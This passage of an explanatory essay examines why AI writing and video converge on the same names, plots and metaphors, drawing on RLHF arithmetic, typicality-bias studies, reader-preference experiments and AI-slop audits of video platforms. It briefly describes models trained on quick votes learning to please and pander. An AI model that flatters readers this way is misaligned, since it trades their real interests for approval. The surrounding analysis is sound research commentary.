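| Readers who love A | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Readers who love B | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Readers who love C | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| Average value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Borda count | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

In a vote between S and any one of A, B or C, two of the three groups choose S, so S has a Borda count of 2/3, or 0.67. A wins a third of the votes against S and half against each of the other two, which averages 0.44. S therefore comes first, although it has the lowest average value. The votes record which story each reader preferred but not by how much, so the result would be the same if a favourite were worth 150 instead of 15.

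Although S ranks first, its share of the model's stories depends on how strongly the developers optimise. In this example, voters prefer S to each favourite by two to one, and the usual reward model fits those votes exactly if it scores S 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher. RLHF then multiplies the odds of S against any favourite by 2^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model starts by writing each style a quarter of the time, S rises to 84% of its stories when β is 0.25, and to 99.7% when β is 0.1.

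Variety would serve these readers better. If the model chose A, B or C at random, every reader would get their favourite style a third of the time, for an average value of 5 instead of 4. If it first prompted readers for their preferred style, every reader would get a value of 15.

Style S wins for a similar reason to Klein's "least objectionable" television programme. But the example depends on every group ranking S second. If each group ranked it last, it would lose every vote. No study has shown that raters rank lighthouse stories second in this way, and whether readers enjoy such stories is a separate question.

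### How a preference for familiar text narrows the output

Raters' preference for familiar text, known as typicality bias, may also push a model towards repetition. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) bases the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better.

To see what this does to a model, let p(y) be the probability that the starting model writes a particular story y, and let q(y) be the story's true quality. The starting model's probabilities serve as a measure of familiarity, since it learned them from a huge amount of text. With typicality bias, the reward for a story is:

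r(y) = q(y) + α ln p(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. If β is again the weight of the drift penalty, the best possible trade-off between reward and drift gives each story a new probability proportional to:

p(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Substituting the reward into this expression turns the familiarity term into another power of p(y), so the new probability is proportional to:

p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β)

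Among stories of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels out, so training raises their original probabilities to a power above one and rescales them to add up to 100%. For example, if α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the power is 5. Two equally good stories that started at 60% and 40% then have relative weights of 0.6^5 = 0.078 and 0.4^5 = 0.010, or about 88% and 12% after rescaling.

The effect should be strongest in creative writing, where many answers are about equally good and the choice between them can depend on familiarity. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model had to begin a story with "He was still in the building". All three samples were detective stories, and two featured a Detective Miller in a warehouse.

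The same arithmetic could let a fairly rare kind of story dominate a model's output. Suppose 4% of a model's stories follow a lighthouse pattern, and the other 96% are divided equally among 960 different patterns. The lighthouse pattern is then 40 times as common as any other. A power of 2 would raise its share to 62.5%, and a power of 3 to 98.5%. Real stories don't divide this neatly. The 3,053 stories in OLMo's data don't all share a plot, and stories about one popular cartoon character might form a larger group. But the output can differ greatly from the training data even if no rater particularly likes lighthouses.

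To test whether raters have the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer that was more probable under a pre-trained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated strength of the bias, α, was 0.57 with one pre-trained model and 0.65 with another, each plus or minus about 0.07.

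This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but weaker evidence that they do so irrationally. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer answer may also be more predictable. The dataset also consists largely of ordinary requests for help, not fiction. Developers cannot put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much a model will narrow, because the researchers measured average probability per word fragment, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole text.

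*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that if raters are biased towards conventional answers, even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve that bias, and collecting more of their choices wouldn't help.

Typicality bias also can't explain by itself why the character is called Elias. The bias makes likely names more likely, but Elias appears only 2.7 times per million words in novels, so it can hardly be among their most common names. Something else must first have made it a likely answer to a request for a story that gives no other details. The post-training stories are a plausible source, since the name Elara appears 108 times per million words in them and almost never in novels.

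### Causes that don't depend on raters' taste

Language models also repeat themselves when raters would have no reason to prefer one answer over another. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of attempts.

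Something similar happens with names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the names a model used most, it concentrated on new ones and used more invented names. Elias and the lighthouse may therefore come from a more general tendency to settle on one answer.

Part of this tendency arises before preference training. Jang and colleagues gave models target distributions, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%, and scored how far the actual answers differed from the target, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). They tested OLMo 2, an earlier relative of the model in the story experiment, after each stage of training.

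| Stage of training | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.236 |
| After training on sample answers | 0.321 |
| After preference training with DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers | 0.442 |

After next-word prediction alone, the model was already far from the targets. About 44% of the later increase in distance came during preference training and 41% during training on sample answers. A version of Mistral 7B that its developers say had no RLHF stage showed the same problem, with a distance of 0.45 compared with 0.20 for its pre-trained version. These tests involved choosing letters or numbers, so the proportions may be different for stories.

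*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on sample answers can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the examples. The choice of examples therefore matters, which is one reason to take Hamilton and Mimno's suspicion of small datasets seriously. In one collection of 1,650 training stories written to satisfy several instructions at once, 20.4% contained one of the 11 words, compared with 2.6% of stories derived from WildChat, a large set of real conversations with ChatGPT.

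Different companies' models might also repeat the same names and settings because their training data overlaps. Hamilton and Mimno think it likely that all current models have been trained on preference data containing these words, but they could inspect only OLMo's. If some of that data came from other chatbots, the names one model uses most could spread to later models.

Safety training is another possible explanation. The stories in OLMo's post-training data included adult content and crude humour that the finished model rarely produces. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may steer models away from such material and from copyrighted characters, leaving the most harmless stories. They did not test this, and, as with ChatGPT's jokes, it would better explain why the stories are inoffensive than why they are so alike.

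Models also usually have no record of what they wrote for other people. A novelist who finished a lighthouse story yesterday would probably choose another setting today, but a chatbot without such a record is as likely to choose a lighthouse as it was the first time.

### How alike are different models?

The stories suggest that switching to a rival company's chatbot may not bring much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued the same about open-ended requests in general. They collected 26,070 such requests from WildChat and studied 100 in detail, sampling 50 answers per request from each of 25 leading models.

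The researchers compared answers using embeddings. The similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity between the 50 answers, and in 79% of cases the average was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

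Some of the matches were word for word. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". In the paper's best-known example, the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and a two-dimensional plot of the 1,250 answers showed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

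*Artificial Hivemind* also compares reward models' scores with human ratings. Twenty-five people judged each answer or pair of answers in a large sample, and they often disagreed. The reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. This fits the idea that a reward model may score one answer above another when people rate the two equally, and that training then teaches the language model to favour that kind of answer habitually. But correlations usually fall when answers differ less in quality, even if the judge is equally good, so the result may overstate the problem.

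*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the original study's main findings. The researchers collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. The total exceeds 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. The researchers also labelled 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models, and found that 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

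The models had therefore settled on one dominant metaphor with a long tail of rarer ones, rather than on two. This correction doesn't make the models look much more original. In the new sample, much of the tail came from five models that often answered with a list. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other topics may produce more variety.

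Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that the original study compared its scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. This makes 0.8 look more remarkable than it is, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. They found that answers expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with settings meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

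The original study also had no human answers to compare with the models'. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many human writers might use the same metaphor. Without knowing how many would, researchers can't tell whether the models have narrowed the range of human expression or copied it faithfully.

Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply, but the current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the two groups of metaphors as "visually prominent regions" in a plot and says the figure for unrelated requests is not a matched baseline. It also calls changes in how people use a finished model "an important part of the solution", whereas the quoted version emphasised training.

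In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (October 2026), Davey, Adelöw and colleagues provide a human comparison, though not for the same requests. They took 390 chat requests in 13 languages, each already answered by about three volunteers, and sampled 50 answers per request from each of 23 open models.

| Two answers to the same request, from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
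| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, which the models handled poorly, the people's answers were more alike. The gap was larger when Davey and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different people. This larger gap also appeared when they counted shared sequences of letters instead of using embeddings, and when they cut every answer to 500 characters. Length could matter because the models wrote about four times as much as people did. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models and different people, so longer answers may account for some of that smaller gap.

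The evidence now supports the claim that individual models repeat themselves a great deal, and that different models are probably somewhat more alike than different people. This is a narrower claim than the name "Artificial Hivemind" implies. None of these studies measured whether using such models makes people think alike. Nor has anyone published a large set of human answers to the same bare request for a story, which would be difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people online to answer three of their prompts as a trial, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

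## Poems and fiction that readers prefer and also find kitschy

Someone who reads a single story about a lighthouse may enjoy it very much, not knowing that the model has written thousands more. In several experiments, people who didn't know who had written the texts preferred AI-written poems or fiction to the work of skilled human writers. This could mean that the AI's work was good, or that people reading quickly prefer whatever is easiest to like.

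### Imitations of famous poets

The best-known of these experiments used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now obsolete. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, collected five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978). They asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five. When 1,634 people guessed which poems humans had written, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

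Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by ChatGPT and five by human poets, on 14 qualities. On a seven-point scale, the AI poems scored about 1.05 points higher for overall quality, and each of them scored higher than every human poem. The gap was largest for rhythm, and originality was the only quality with no significant difference.

The researchers told some of these people that poets had written all the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing. People who thought they were reading AI poems rated them about 0.81 points lower than people who thought they were reading human ones, whoever the real author was. So readers preferred the AI's poems even though they rated poems lower when they thought AI had written them.

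Porter and Machery think people liked the AI poems because they were simpler. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they complained 144 times that a human poem didn't make sense, but only 29 times that an AI poem didn't. The AI's imitation of Sylvia Plath was plainly about sadness, while a poem by T. S. Eliot satirised a newspaper that no longer exists. About 90% of the participants in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year at most, and they had little reason to study a difficult poem, even though doing so may be rewarding.

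Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, objects to the word "indistinguishable". A simple rule based on verse form and rhyme correctly sorts about 88% of both the AI and the human poems, so the participants apparently didn't know what to look for. One of the "AI" poems was the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. Davis points out that most of these poets weren't writing for a mass audience, and that Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have done better. The experiment therefore compared easy poems with hard ones as well as AI poems with human ones.

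*What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, an article in the newsletter Read Max, offers another explanation. People want to prefer human writing, so they may first guess which text is human, often wrongly, and then favour it. This probably explains little of the poetry result, because Porter and Machery had told about two-thirds of the raters who the author was. To produce the average gap of 1.05 on their own, the remaining third would have had to rate the AI poems about three points higher than the human ones.

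### Expert and ordinary readers

AI fiction has done much worse with experts than with other readers. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Business students preferred a small model's film synopses to those by average writers about 58% of the time. Literature students preferred AI stories 23% of the time, and two panels of literary experts did so 13% and 2% of the time.

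Marco and colleagues then modelled each reader's taste from features such as sentence length and emotional tone. Most ordinary readers gave more weight to elaborate sentences, a rich vocabulary and ease of reading, while most experts gave more to a range of themes, varied sentence rhythm and changes of emotion. But the experts also had better human writing to choose from, including stories from The New Yorker, so taste may not explain the whole gap. The AI stories came from early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

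A later experiment avoided this problem by showing both kinds of reader the same texts. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which.

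| AI text | Readers | Chose the AI text as better written | Chose the AI text as closer to the author's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Trained writers | 27% | 29% |
| Instructions only | General readers | 57% | 51% |
| Trained on the author's books | Trained writers | 58% | 74% |
| Trained on the author's books | General readers | 70% | 80% |

The percentages in the first two rows are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences sound stronger than the percentages do. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for style among trained writers corresponds to choosing the AI text 74% of the time.

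When the models had only instructions, the two groups of readers disagreed about the same texts, which is good evidence that their tastes differ. When the models were trained on an author's books, the experts came to favour the AI excerpts as well. The training also removed most of the signs of AI writing, so a detection program flagged only 3% of the AI excerpts, down from 97%.

The models and the human writers were both imitating other authors, but the trained models had learned from each author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 passages. The excerpts were also too short to test plot. General readers barely agreed with one another about quality, so the averages hide a wide range of individual tastes.

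In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz that paired passages by five well-known authors with versions that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote after reading them. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's writing. According to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Claude's version got 65% of the vote against a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan but between 44% and 50% in the other four pairs, so its overall lead depended on one passage.

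Close readers disagreed too. The post's author preferred the human passage every time and thought that many of Claude's metaphors made no sense, but one commenter admired the passage Claude wrote in answer to Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*, about a man who writes letters with several meanings.

### Why language models might produce kitsch

Kitsch is a usually disparaging word for things like garden gnomes and sentimental songs, which have the outward features of art but aim mainly at mass appeal. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, use the idea to explain how people can like AI writing and still find it hollow. They take three criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka:

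- **Stock emotions.** Kitsch depicts subjects that move almost everyone, such as love, family or nostalgia. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg called these the "lowest common denominators of experience". A more unusual or complicated feeling would reach fewer people.
- **Competent but conventional form.** The audience must recognise the subject at once, so the work can be neither clumsy nor experimental. A painter who wanted to make kitsch in 1900 would not have invented cubism.
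- **Little artistic value.** Kitsch adds almost nothing to what people already associate with its subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet reminds its owner of a happy trip to Paris but offers no new way of seeing the tower.

Klinge and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models leads to all three. Learning to predict the next word favours common phrases over original ones, and stock emotions too, because simple feelings are more common in the training text than any particular complicated one. RLHF then pushes the model towards whatever raters like, and the model has no inner life to communicate.

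Klinge and colleagues call the kitschy result almost inevitable, but the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggests that the clichés, at least, can be avoided. It also used GPT-4o, and further training on one novelist's work made the model more likely to produce that novelist's unusual phrasing. The imitations might still count as kitsch, since Klinge and colleagues say that kitsch borrows its style from other artists.

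Marco and colleagues cite separate research in which RLHF reduced a measure of originality by about 30%. The measure is based on how much of a text can be pieced together from phrases already on the web.

### Ten pairs of stories

Klinge and colleagues tested whether readers notice kitsch, using ten winning stories from a competition for very short fiction. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each in under 20 words, then wrote a new story from the summary without seeing the original. In one original, a drunk father screams a child's name in a playground while other parents hurry their own children away. In GPT-4o's version, a father clutches his dead daughter's toy lion and resolves to honour her memory by changing.

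In a pilot study, 60 people judged which story in each pair was kitschier and chose the AI's 50.7% of the time. This even split hid a disagreement about what the word meant. In the main study, 101 people each chose one of four definitions, applied it to five pairs, and said which story in each pair they had enjoyed more. The last two columns are estimates that allow for differences between readers and between stories.

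| What the reader took kitsch to mean | Readers | Found the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, if they found it kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more, if they found the human one kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged writing | 35 | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing that is instantly easy to understand | 17 | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
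| Something for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

Overall, readers found the AI story kitschier in 59.5% of judgements and enjoyed it more in 67%. Enjoyment didn't differ significantly between the four groups.

People who took kitsch to mean bad art seem to have used the word mostly for whichever story they liked less. That would explain why they called the AI stories kitschier only about a third of the time, since about two-thirds of readers' choices favoured those stories. The first two groups, whose definitions were close to Kulka's first two criteria, usually found the AI story kitschier, and were more likely to enjoy it when they did. Sentimentality and simplicity may have helped the AI stories, although the experiment didn't vary either one separately.

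Klinge and colleagues didn't ask readers whether a story had added anything to their view of its subject, which is Kulka's third criterion. The results therefore show that people found these stories more sentimental and easier to read, but not that the stories lacked artistic value. They also used only one simple request and one model, GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. A more detailed request might have produced a less tidy ending. They didn't compare models with and without RLHF, so the experiment can't show that training on people's preferences caused the sentimentality.

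### Is it enough that people like it?

If a poem's only purpose is to please its readers, then ChatGPT's poems were better than the famous poets' for the people in the experiment. Marginal Revolution's blog post *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024) says that pointing to the public's poor taste doesn't much weaken the result. Marco and colleagues also doubt that there is one universal standard of good writing. Judging poems only by whether they please readers has the advantage that no critic can overrule a reader. But it makes "people like it, but it's bad" almost a contradiction, and many people say that about things they enjoy.

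Klinge and colleagues think art should enrich or transform how people experience a subject, not just please them, and that it may need to disturb them or resist easy interpretation. Davis thinks it "close to being an objective truth" that one of Walt Whitman's poems is better than ChatGPT's imitation, because it is richer and more thought-provoking. But he adds that it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the imitation, which is cheerful and shallow.

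Psychologists have suggested that people need both kinds of work. Klinge and colleagues describe a theory, developed by their co-author Ortlieb with Claus-Christian Carbon, that people want familiar, easy things more when they feel vulnerable and are more open to challenging ones when they feel secure. The same person might want a comforting poem after a funeral and a difficult one on holiday.

This last view gives the best reason to distrust quick votes. Participants in the kitsch study took about 22 minutes to read ten stories and answer questions, so they had little chance to notice whether a story improved on a second reading. Chatbot users likewise give advice a thumbs-up before they know whether it worked. A model trained on such votes would learn to write comforting work for everyone, including people who want a challenge. That would be pandering if readers, on reflection, wanted something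 else, but none of these experiments asked readers later which texts they remembered or wanted to reread.

### Better stories that are more alike

Comparing one AI text with one human text also can't show how variety changes across a collection, which can become more monotonous even if every story in it improves. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out that current evaluations miss changes in variety.

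Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found both effects in one experiment. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third had no help, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers could use AI.

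Stories by people offered five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories written without help, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Readers also enjoyed them more, though they didn't find them funnier. Before writing, participants took a creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. The least creative gained the most, with their stories rated up to 26.6% better written, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

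Doshi and Hauser asked readers whether each story had changed what they expected of future stories. Stories by writers who were offered five AI ideas scored higher on this too, which complicates the idea that AI writing only confirms what readers already expect. But people wrote these stories themselves and used AI only for ideas.

The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea from GPT-4 raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, although the unaided stories' scores spanned only about eight points. The writers stayed close to GPT-4's suggestions, and a model that repeats itself will give many writers similar suggestions. Each writer still has a reason to accept the help, because readers judge the stories one at a time.

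Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for a similar loss in ordinary writing by measuring how much complexity varied between texts. They used Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news from the website Patch, all from 2018 onwards. Variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On Reddit and in the abstracts, greater AI use predicted later falls in variation, but this link wasn't significant for local news.

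Such trends are weak evidence of cause. The abstracts were becoming more alike before ChatGPT existed, and the Reddit analysis looked back over 20 months at a time but had only 83 months of data.

Sourati and colleagues' editing experiment gives more direct evidence. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The meaning stayed much the same, but across the datasets and models, rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, which is a fall of about 11% to 29% in standard deviation. The researchers gave neutral instructions, such as to improve clarity, so writing can become more uniform even when nobody asks for it to be more engaging.

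In the story-writing experiment *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories combined more genres when AI did more of the creative work, which is partial evidence against a tendency towards formula. They averaged 4.07 genres each when AI did the most, compared with 3.45 when people wrote without it. The stories also relied less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. Mixing genres makes each story more varied, but the stories may still be more alike if most writers mix the same ones.

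## AI-made videos, posts and music on large platforms

Viewers on YouTube or TikTok affect which videos get made next, unlike the readers in the experiments on poems and stories, whose votes had no effect on what the models wrote next. The platform shows a video to more people if viewers respond to it, and may pay its maker according to how many watch, so the maker has a reason to produce more videos like it. This can push AI-made content towards whatever gets the most engagement, even if nobody trains a model on clicks.

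### Copying the winners

Many video generators have free or cheap versions. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) lists PixVerse, Sora and Grok among the apps people use to make videos for platforms such as TikTok.

Low costs change which videos are worth making. Suppose a platform pays 5 cents per thousand views. A video that costs $500 to film needs ten million views to cover its cost, while one that costs 50 cents to generate needs only 10,000. For $50, a maker can post a hundred generated videos. If one of them reaches a million views, it covers the cost of all hundred, and the maker can make the next hundred as variations on it.

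This resembles best-of-N sampling, with the public in place of the reward model. Users of best-of-N normally don't see the losing drafts, but here viewers see some of them. The maker also starts each round from the last winner, so after several rounds she may be making videos she would never have thought of at the start.

Some successful channels look like the result of such a process. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* examined the top 100 trending YouTube channels in each country in October 2025. The most-viewed AI channel, Bandar Apna Dost from India, had 2.07 billion views across more than 500 videos, mainly about a realistic monkey in human situations. Many were variations on the same set-ups. A South Korean channel, Three Minutes Wisdom, had 2.02 billion views across 140 videos, which typically showed cute pets defeating wild animals. These examples fit the explanation but don't prove it, because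 Kapwing didn't trace how either channel arrived at its formula, and people also made repetitive series before AI.

Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost could earn $4.25 million a year, or about $2 per thousand views. That estimate is probably far too high if most views came from Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, whose makers usually report earning a few cents per thousand views. At 5 cents per thousand, 2.07 billion views would earn about $100,000, which is still a good return on videos that cost very little to make.

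### Vibes and Sora, two feeds of AI video

In September 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of only AI-made videos. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) describes a feed inside the Meta AI app where people could make short videos, share them, and remix other people's by adding music or changing the style. OpenAI's Sora was a separate app whose users could also put themselves and their friends into videos.

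OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in *Sora 2* of everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning). He said that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had improved their lives, and promised significant changes if they didn't. If those changes failed, OpenAI would close the service. But he also said the app would help people scroll endlessly and be angry if that was what they truly wanted.

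OpenAI said it was not optimising for time spent in the feed. By default, Sora favoured videos from people the user knew or followed, and videos likely to inspire the user to make their own. Users could give the ranking system instructions in ordinary language, and the app would periodically ask about their well-being. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists signals the ranking could use, including views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of something. It also rules out low-quality videos made mainly as engagement bait.

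Rewarding remixes instead of viewing time still means optimising for a proxy, because a remix is also a form of engagement. The most remixed videos may simply be the easiest to copy, such as those showing a familiar face in a silly situation. Every's *OpenAI Made Video Creation Effortless* (October 2025) describes AI-made videos of Sam Altman stealing computer chips from a shop and barbecuing prawns, and expresses a wish for a single day without him in the feed. This is one person's impression of a new app, but it suggests that a feed can become repetitive even when it doesn't aim to keep people watching.

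Nearly all Sora users made a video on their first day, and 70% did so when they came back, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the app's developers. But most people seem not to have come back for long. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* cites figures from Appfigures, an app-tracking company, showing that monthly downloads fell from 3.2 million in November to 1.2 million in January. Dailey, a blogger, cites estimates that users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora in December, compared with 90 on TikTok.

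Outside estimates of Sora's use are hard to reconcile. RCTV reports data posted by a technology investor in which only 2% of users were still active after seven days and 1% after thirty. About 8.4 million people had downloaded the app by the end of December, so at those rates roughly 80,000 to 170,000 of them would have opened it on a typical day, plus about 70,000 new users. But Dailey cites an estimate of 750,000 daily users that month. The retention figures may be too low or cover only some users.

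On 24 March 2026, just under six months after the first users joined Sora, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, adds that the number of users had halved from a peak of about a million. Staff also worried that low-quality videos made for engagement would damage OpenAI's reputation, despite the rule against engagement bait. The app closed on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports a closing date of 24 September for the service that let other companies' software use the model.

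If Sora cost a million dollars a day when it had 500,000 users, OpenAI was spending about $2 per user per day. The videos were cheap for users to make partly because OpenAI paid for the computing.

Meta has been more positive about Vibes but has released few numbers. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that retention was "looking good so far" and that use was growing quickly each week, but he gave no retention figure in the remarks recorded by Meta (2025). PPC Land reported that the number of images and videos people made in the Meta AI app rose more than tenfold after the launch, but this doesn't measure how much people watched. Social Media Today reported that Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico in early 2026. An undated Meta help page describes Vibes as a working app and website that accept only AI-made videos.

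Sora's closure doesn't show that people dislike AI video. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports estimates of 4.7 million monthly users for Sora in March and 7.8 million for Kling, a Chinese video generator. *Why Sora failed* (2026), by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok. People who wanted a large audience therefore had good reason to make videos in Sora and post them on those larger platforms, where AI videos also compete with everything people film themselves.

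### How much AI video new users see

Critics call much of this material AI slop, meaning AI-made content that seems low in effort or meaning and is usually produced in bulk. The most widely cited figures on its share of feeds come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. In October 2025 its researchers opened a new YouTube account and watched the first 500 Shorts in its feed. They classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", compulsive and nonsensical videos that may or may not involve AI.

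The researchers repeated the test on TikTok in May 2026. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* states that 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) were AI slop. Among 10,742 videos featured under popular tags, the share of slop was 57.4% in the children's category and about a third in science and education, health, and history, but under 2% in fitness, music and fashion. Makers of slop may prefer subjects that suit animation or where viewers can't easily spot mistakes.

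Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content made to collect views or influence politics. But its researchers counted any video with obvious AI-generated visuals, along with low-quality compilations that had AI scripts and voices. The 59% therefore includes carefully made AI videos and leaves out slop realistic enough to fool the researchers. It measures how much recognisable AI video TikTok showed the account more than how bad the videos were.

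Each test also used a single account. If the 500 TikTok videos were independent draws, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, but a feed adapts to what the viewer does, so a second account might have produced a quite different result. The seven months between the tests could explain some of the gap between YouTube and TikTok. Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject, since reports like these attract video-makers to its site. The counts are a useful warning, but an academic audit would need many accounts in several countries and reviewers who classified the videos independently.

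Other counts have used channels instead of feeds. Kapwing cites a Guardian analysis in which nearly one in ten of the fastest-growing YouTube channels in July 2025 showed only AI-generated content. Sherwood News found that four of the ten channels with the most subscribers in its count that summer consisted entirely of AI videos. These figures are less likely to reflect the quirks of one account, but they cover the most successful channels and don't measure what an ordinary viewer sees.

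TikTok doesn't yet know what a new user likes, so it starts by showing popular videos suitable for a broad audience. A high share of AI videos at this stage may mean that many people find them acceptable, or only that there are a great many of them. By November 2025 TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated. Kapwing's tests can't show which explanation is right, or how much AI video remains once the feed has adapted to a user who skips it.

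### Videos aimed at children

Kapwing found the most AI content among videos for children. Under the tag #cartoonkids, people had made only three of the 100 videos the researchers checked. Slop was much less common under #babytok than under the other tags, but it still made up about a tenth of the videos. These are shares of the videos featured on tag pages, so they don't show what children watched.

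One video used Sesame Street characters to teach counting, but the numbers didn't match the cookies on screen. Its comments were full of short, meaningless strings of letters, which Kapwing says made the video more visible. If so, comments raised the video's ranking even though they expressed no opinion.

Young children are a difficult audience for any system that learns from engagement, because they often can't judge what they are watching. In the model by Immorlica and colleagues, readers limit the harm by refusing anything that isn't worth their time. But a two-year-old learning to count can't tell when a lesson is wrong, and the parent who could may be in another room. Kapwing cites a survey in which only 51% of parents used parental controls on tablets and 47% on smartphones.

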